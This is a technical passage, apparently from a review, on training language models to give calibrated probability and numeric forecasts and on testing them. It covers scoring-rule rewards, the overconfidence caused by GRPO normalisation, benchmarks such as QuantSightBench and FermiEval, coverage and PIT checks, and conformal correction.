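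| Training reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and four gave similar results. Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest. It is strictly proper, but its weight at a threshold of 10% is more than a thousand times smaller than at 50%, so the reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 10%. Only 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", so many forecasts were probably in the low range where Beta(8,8) provides almost no training signal.

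Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 after logarithmic training and 0.1662 after Brier training, which reverses the order in the table. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the difference between the two averages was smaller than the variation between seeds. Results on the logarithmic score were more consistent, with all three models trained on that score doing better than all three trained on the Brier score.

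Calibration error varied from 0.031 to 0.063 between seeds with the same logarithmic reward. The gap between the Brier and CRPS runs in GPU Forecasters was larger than this variation, at 0.081, but those runs used a different model, a different task and much shorter training.

Taking the median of five written probabilities also helped, lowering the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610. A breakdown of the errors suggested that the Brier-trained model extracted more information from the evidence, while logarithmic training produced less random variation between forecasts. This difference held across the three seeds, so Brier training may suit users who can combine several forecasts.

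### Dividing by the group's reward spread

A proper score can still train overconfidence if the reinforcement learning algorithm changes the reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For written forecasts, subtracting the average over G rollouts multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

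Suppose rain has an 80% chance and all the rollouts state probabilities close to 80%. Under the Brier score, a small difference between two stated probabilities changes the reward four times as much if the day is dry as if it rains. The rewards are therefore four times as spread out on dry days, and the division reduces the influence of those days by the same factor. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, training then aims at probabilities proportional to

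qₖ / σₖ,

where qₖ is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the spread of the rewards when k occurs. (This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) For rain, the ratio is 0.8/1 to 0.2/4, or 16 to 1, so the target becomes 94%.

Once the stated probabilities reach 94%, the rewards are 16 times as spread out on dry days, and the target moves to 98%, and so on towards certainty. The logarithmic score has the same problem, because its rewards are also four times as spread out on dry days when the forecasts are near 80%.

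Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest value available. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, but accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

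Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect for questions with several possible outcomes. Dividing by the spread worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score, whichever was used as the reward, and again left accuracy about the same. In theory, the distortion can take forms other than overconfidence, but in their runs it made forecasts too sharp.

Numeric forecasts probably have the same problem. If the rollouts state bell curves with slightly different centres, their CRPS values hardly differ when the outcome falls near those centres and differ most when it falls far from them. Dividing by the spread of these values would then reduce the influence of distant outcomes and favour forecasts that are too narrow.

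Turtel and colleagues left out the division so that the strength of the training signal would come from the scoring rule and not from which forecasts happened to be in the group. They also left out the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because including it would train the model to stay close to its starting version as well as to forecast accurately.

That penalty can preserve the overconfidence that training should remove. Suppose the true chance is 80%, and the starting model writes 99% in nine rollouts out of ten and 80% in the other. Under the Brier score with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy still writes 99% in 86% of rollouts. With a weight of 0.01, this falls to 20%. Without the penalty, nothing keeps the model's other abilities close to where they started, so a developer who removes it should test those abilities separately.

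### Questions in mixed units

A training batch that mixes dollars, degrees and deaths needs a common scale. The following procedure sets that scale before the outcome is known, whereas dividing by the group's spread sets it afterward.

1. **Fix a scale for each question.** Divide its score by a number known before the forecast date, such as the typical past change in the quantity. If there is no history, take the typical width of the intervals that the untrained model writes for the question, and keep that number fixed during training. Never divide by the width that the model in training states, because it can then lower its penalty by exaggerating its uncertainty. For a normal outcome, the expected CRPS divided by the stated standard deviation is 0.56 for an honest forecast and 0.24 for one that is ten times too wide.

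2. **Transform positive quantities that span several orders of magnitude.** Qin and Andriushchenko apply the interval score to the logarithms of the interval's ends and of the outcome. An interval from 10 to 20 then has the same width, 0.69, as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The score stays proper, since taking logarithms preserves the quantiles. If zero is possible, use ln(1 + x/c) with a constant c chosen in advance, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

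3. **Define bins on the new scale.** For example, place the boundaries at fixed multiples of the typical past change above and below the last recorded value. If the model writes its own bins, convert them to cumulative probabilities and compute the CRPS in fixed units. An RPS that simply counts the model's bins would give a perfect score to one bin that covers every possible value.

4. **Use the scaled CRPS if no reasonable scale is available.** The model must then state a distribution with some spread.

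5. **Set penalties and limits after scaling.** An invalid answer should cost more than any plausible valid one. If an honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 100 and an invalid answer costs only 1, the model will learn to write invalid answers. To limit the effect of outliers, cap the distances inside the CRPS, as the robust CRPS does. Capping the finished penalty can make it improper, because beyond the cap a worse forecast costs nothing extra.

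6. **Check the balance before training.** Sample several forecasts per question from the untrained model and compare how much their rewards vary between types of question. If one type dominates, multiply its rewards by a smaller constant. Then keep all the constants fixed, and during training subtract the group's average reward without dividing by its spread.

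## Testing whether numeric uncertainty has improved

A model usually gets better at the score used in its training, but its forecasts may not have improved in other respects. The CRPS barely penalises a model for leaving gaps at round numbers or understating a 1% risk tenfold, and the 90% interval score doesn't penalise a wrong median at all. Comparing models on a single score also favours the one trained on it. Gebetsberger and colleagues found that each of their two fitting methods did better on the score it was fitted with. The test therefore needs new questions and some measures that weren't used in training.

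### Choosing the questions

If a model remembers the answer, a very narrow interval is correct, so the question doesn't test its uncertainty. Questions about events after the end of the training data should avoid this. QuantSightBench, by Qin and Andriushchenko, has 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, with outcomes dated between September 2025 and January 2026. One is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. But the answers to two of the three sample questions in the paper were in the news before September 2025. Developed countries agreed on $300 billion a year in climate finance in November 2024, and the death toll of 260 from the June 2025 Air India crash was public that summer. Anyone building such a test should first try to look up each answer in sources from before the forecast date.

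Telling a model to ignore information it already has is no substitute for testing it without that information. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score between the two approaches.

Unpublished statistics are another source of questions. For *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) calculated 400 figures, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, from raw survey and labour-market data. These figures are unlikely to be in a model's training data, even if the raw data is.

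A real question has only one outcome, so it can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simulated cases of peer review, information leaks and credit risk. The model reads a memo that leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, and the researchers calculate the exact probability from the simulation, such as a 12.3% chance that one company defaults. These outcomes are all yes or no, but Yan and colleagues' two-humped data also allow numeric predictions to be compared with known probabilities.

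### Collecting the forecasts

The test should collect both sampled and stated distributions, because training that rewards one may not change the other. The sampled distribution comes from asking the model each question about 100 times and recording the single number it gives each time. The stated distribution comes from asking the model, in separate runs, for quantiles such as the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% points.

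The prompt should be the same before and after training, because its wording can change how many true values the intervals contain. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, GPT-5.4's intervals contained 68.2% of the true values when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level and 75.3% when it specified 90%.

Evaluations should also count invalid answers. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions with a small reasoning budget, and its median error on the rest was 5.9%. With a large budget, it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%. The small budget looks better only because the model answered mostly easier questions. Comparing models on questions that both answered removes this bias.

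### Scores, coverage and a histogram

It helps to report both the logarithmic score and the CRPS, because they differ most on overconfidence and tails. The logarithmic score requires a density, which a few stated quantiles don't determine, so the tester has to choose a rule for filling in the density between the quantiles and in the tails, and use the same rule for every model.

The CRPS of a few stated quantiles is roughly twice the weighted average of their pinball losses. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) weights each level by the width of the probability interval around it. For the five levels above, this gives the median two and a half times the weight of the 5% quantile. Equal weights would give too much influence to levels that are close together.

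A good test measures coverage at several levels, since a model can be well calibrated at one level but not at others. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) averages the absolute gap between stated and actual coverage over a grid of levels. The test also needs enough questions. With 100 questions, the measured coverage of a calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a result of 85% is only weak evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is just under 1 point.

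Overall coverage can hide large differences between groups of questions. In *TinyCast* (2026), a small time-series model's 80% intervals contained 68.0% of outcomes overall, but 83.0% at short horizons and 60.0% at long ones. Groups should depend only on facts known at the time of the forecast, such as the horizon or the unit.

A histogram of probability integral transform (PIT) values shows calibration at all levels at once. The PIT value for a question is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the true one. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PIT values fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If the outcomes are normal and the forecasts have half the right standard deviation, 26% fall in each of the two outermost tenths, making the histogram U-shaped. Forecasts with twice the right standard deviation put 0.5% in each and produce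 a hump in the middle. A slope means that the forecasts are generally too high or too low.

For whole numbers, the cumulative probability jumps at the true value, and the PIT is a random point within the jump. In the earlier football example, forecast A's cumulative probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 at 2 goals, so the PIT is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7.

### A calibrated forecast that is useless

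Suppose a port handles between 0 and 100 tonnes of freight on quiet days and between 900 and 1,000 tonnes on busy days, with every amount in each range equally likely. Half the days are busy, and the timetable shows which. One forecaster reads the timetable. The other ignores it and gives the same forecast every day, with half the probability spread over each range.

| Forecaster | 90% interval | Coverage | Average CRPS | Average logarithmic score |
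|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the timetable | 5–95 or 905–995 | 90% | 16.7 | 4.61 |
| Ignores the timetable | 10–990 | 90% | 233 | 5.30 |

The second forecaster's intervals have the right coverage at every level, on both quiet and busy days, and the PIT histogram is flat. But an interval from 10 to 990 tonnes doesn't help the port decide how many workers it needs. The interval's width and both scores show the problem. A separate histogram for quiet days would too, because all the PIT values on those days are below 0.5.

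The logarithmic scores differ by 0.69, or ln 2, which is the amount of information the timetable provides. Dai and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no questions. Always reporting the overall frequency is calibrated, but its expected logarithmic score falls short of the best possible by the amount of information the inputs carry about the outcome.

A simple baseline helps detect forecasts like this. For a quantity with a history, the baseline can be the distribution of its past changes. For other questions, even a crude rule is informative. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models for ranges that would contain the measured performance of various algorithms. Random intervals contained the true value 36.5% of the time, and seven of the eight models did worse, although the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals.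 Hobor and colleagues compared their models' estimates of percentages with a constant guess of 50%. The models were closer on 88.9% of the personality questions but on only 60.9% of those from a US health survey. *OpenEstimate* (2025) uses a more intuitive measure, the number of real observations that would be as informative as the model's forecast. For six leading models, that number was about five.

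### FermiEval

In October 2025, *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation problems from Science Olympiad competitions. One question asks how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the answer to that question is 13, for 10¹³. The benchmark has 500 questions for fitting corrections and 500 for testing. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% levels.

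Intervals stated at 99% confidence contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Coverage stayed roughly constant as the stated confidence rose from 90% to 99.8%. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage and the effect of a later correction on all three models' average interval scores.

| Stated level | Coverage of written intervals | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities | Fall in interval score after conformal correction |
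|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 25% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 28% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 59% |

The researchers built the second kind of interval from the first token's probabilities, adding candidate answers from the most likely down until their total probability reached the stated level. These intervals covered far more of the correct answers than the written intervals did. But at the 90% level their interval score was worse, at 33.3 compared with 27.9 (lower is better), because their extra width raised the score more than their extra coverage reduced it.

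To explain the flat coverage, the paper proposes a "perception tunnel". In each run, the model takes account of only a random slice of its full distribution, containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole. An interval stated at level 1 − α then has an actual coverage of

β(1 − α).

With β = 0.65, this gives 59%, 62%, 64% and 65% at the four levels, which is close to the observed pattern.

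The theory also suggests a repair. For a 90% interval, ask the same question many times and take the 5% quantile of all the lower ends and the 95% quantile of all the upper ends. Under the theory, the probability below a lower end varies evenly between αβ/2 and αβ/2 + (1 − β) from run to run. Its α/2 quantile is

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2,

which is the correct position whatever β is. The paper's experiments test other corrections instead.

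The theory assumes that the full distribution is right and that each run uses too little of it. If the distribution is in the wrong place, combining intervals from many runs won't fix it. *CausalDS* (2026) provides some evidence on this from AI agents that estimate treatment effects from data. Of the agents' 95% intervals that missed the true effect, 72% were centred close enough to it but were too narrow, while 27% had an estimate that was too far off.

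### Measurements from 2026

On QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, none of the 11 models reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals, even though all of them could search a news archive. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

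Coverage depended heavily on the size of the answer. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. All the models gave wider intervals on average where their estimates were less accurate, so interval width gave some indication of which questions were hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still contained only 68.0% of the true values.

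Hobor and colleagues found much lower coverage in the same month. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. The prompt's wording may explain part of the shortfall. It asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population statistic, which could mean the sampling error of a large survey instead of the model's own uncertainty.

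Some language models were still overconfident in October 2026. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments covered between 45.8% and 53.5% of outcomes. In another test, the average interval for one measure became more than nine times as wide, but coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. Most of the extra width must have been on questions where the interval already contained the outcome or still missed it after widening.

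Competition results are more encouraging. In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, a team of the best forecasting bots outscored a team of professional forecasters by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 23.2 points on numeric questions. The sample is small, however. The result also doesn't show that each bot was calibrated, because Metaculus averaged the bots' distributions, and the average of several narrow distributions is wider than a typical individual one.

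### Reading the distribution from hidden states

Drawing 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, but Piskorz and colleagues trained probes on a model's samples that can estimate seven quantiles of the sampled distribution from one pass over the prompt. The probes require access to the model's hidden states. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude, and another predicts the value on that scale.

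On synthetic number series, the probes' 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. A related probe for the mean predicted the next value of a series about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The probes were less reliable on new kinds of data. On real data sets absent from training, the 90% intervals contained 82.1% of the samples, and the intervals from probes trained only on synthetic series contained 67.7%.

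Because the probes imitate the samples, they also reproduce any overconfidence in those samples. A probe can therefore show that a model's stated interval differs from its sampled distribution, but not which of the two is closer to the truth.

Such a difference also doesn't prove that the model is dishonest. Proving that would require evidence that the model has a better forecast than the one it reports. If a probe trained on real outcomes gave intervals that scored much better on new questions than the model's stated intervals, the hidden state must have contained useful information that the model left out of its answer. Even then, the model might just be bad at writing intervals.

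### Repairs without retraining

Changing the prompt is the easiest fix, and naming a confidence level in it helped. The answer format can matter too. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one successful bot developer switched from asking for percentiles to asking for a mean and a standard deviation.

Raising the temperature widens the sampled distribution. If the temperature T applied to complete numbers, it would multiply the standard deviation of a normal distribution by √T, so doubling the spread would take T = 4. In practice, it applies to each token, and a temperature that high also produces stray digits and invalid answers. For stated intervals, a higher temperature mainly makes the endpoints vary more between runs.

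Post-hoc recalibration corrects the stated levels using past results. If 95% of true values fall below the model's stated 99% quantile, that quantile can serve as the 95% quantile. Metaculus used a similar correction on its bots' yes-or-no forecasts and lowered their Brier score by 0.016. The method works only if coverage rises with the stated level. In FermiEval, coverage stayed near 65%, so no stated level would have given an interval that contained 90% of the true values.

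Conformal prediction changes the intervals themselves, using n questions with known answers. For each question, it measures the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval, counting it as negative if the value is inside. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and, for 90% coverage, takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, which is the 451st for FermiEval's 500 questions. It then moves both ends of every new interval outward by that distance. If the distance is 2 powers of ten, an interval from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷. As long as the new questions are statistically like the old ones, the corrected intervals will have at least 90% coverage on average, however bad the original intervals were.

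This correction brought all three FermiEval models close to their stated levels and lowered their interval scores, so the gain in coverage outweighed the added width. When questions have different units, the correction should multiply each interval's width instead of adding a fixed amount. Hobor and colleagues did this and restored coverage to near 95% in most cases, with multipliers typically between 2 and 5. Their formula extends the interval by that many original widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide, although they describe the widening as two to five times.

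They recommend at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a 95% interval needs at least 19, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list. With 19 questions, coverage still varies by about 5 percentage points from one set of calibration questions to another, compared with about 1 point with 500.

The coverage guarantee fails if conditions differ from those in the calibration data. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when language models were shown unanimous wrong answers, which the calibration data did not include. Intervals with reliable coverage can also be too wide to be useful. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compared several conformal methods on numeric ratings from language models, and the methods that most consistently reached 90% coverage gave the widest intervals.

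Conformal prediction also can't give a model information about which cases are risky. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) forecasts British electricity prices for every hour of 2025. The price was above £200 per megawatt-hour in 52 of the 8,759 hours. The paper compares a neural network with a random forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices and so retains past spikes. It also tests a combination of these two and a linear model, with separate weights at each quantile.

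| Forecast | Average CRPS (£) | Width of 90% interval (£) | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, hours above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.59 | 32.5 | 89.5% | 12% |
| Neural network with conformal correction | not reported | 34.1 | 90.0% | 19% |
| Random forest | 5.85 | 36.6 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Combination | 5.14 | 32.8 | 90.0% | 65% |

The network had a slightly better CRPS than the forest and almost perfect overall coverage, but it missed most of the spikes. The conformal correction helped little because it moved the interval ends by the same amounts in every hour. Low coverage in hours chosen by their outcome doesn't by itself prove a forecast is bad. Even perfect 90% intervals would leave about 438 of the year's prices above their upper ends, and many of these could be spikes. But the combination covered 65% of the spikes with intervals hardly wider than the network's, so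 the network could have done much better.

Comparing the original and retrained models, each with and without the same conformal correction, helps show whether retraining is worthwhile. If the retrained model's advantage disappears once both have the correction, it learned little more than a suitable typical interval width, which could have been set using a few hundred questions with known answers. If the advantage remains, the retrained model makes better estimates or is better at distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

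### Common failures

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Samples are nearly all the same number | Pointwise reward, later tuning or low temperature | Sample at temperature 1, then reward the rollouts as a group |
| Intervals have the same relative width on every question | The model learned a typical width, not how hard each question is | Plot width against error, and train with a proper score on questions of varied difficulty |
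| Coverage stays flat as the stated level rises | Written intervals leave out the tails | Apply a conformal correction, or combine intervals from many runs |
| Wide intervals still miss | Wrong centre, unit or order of magnitude | Check the units and the evidence before widening further |
| Forecasts have spikes at round numbers | Rounded records, if the training data have the same spikes; otherwise tuning | Use an interval loss for rounded records, or compare with the base model |
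| Average CRPS is good but the tails are bad | Extremes are rare in training and count little in the average | Add a tail score, or combine with a model that retains past extremes |
| The training score improves but results on new questions get worse | Memorised answers | Stop training earlier, or use more questions |
| The reward rises but coverage falls on the training questions too | A cap, weight or division has made the score improper | Recalculate the unmodified score and remove the change |
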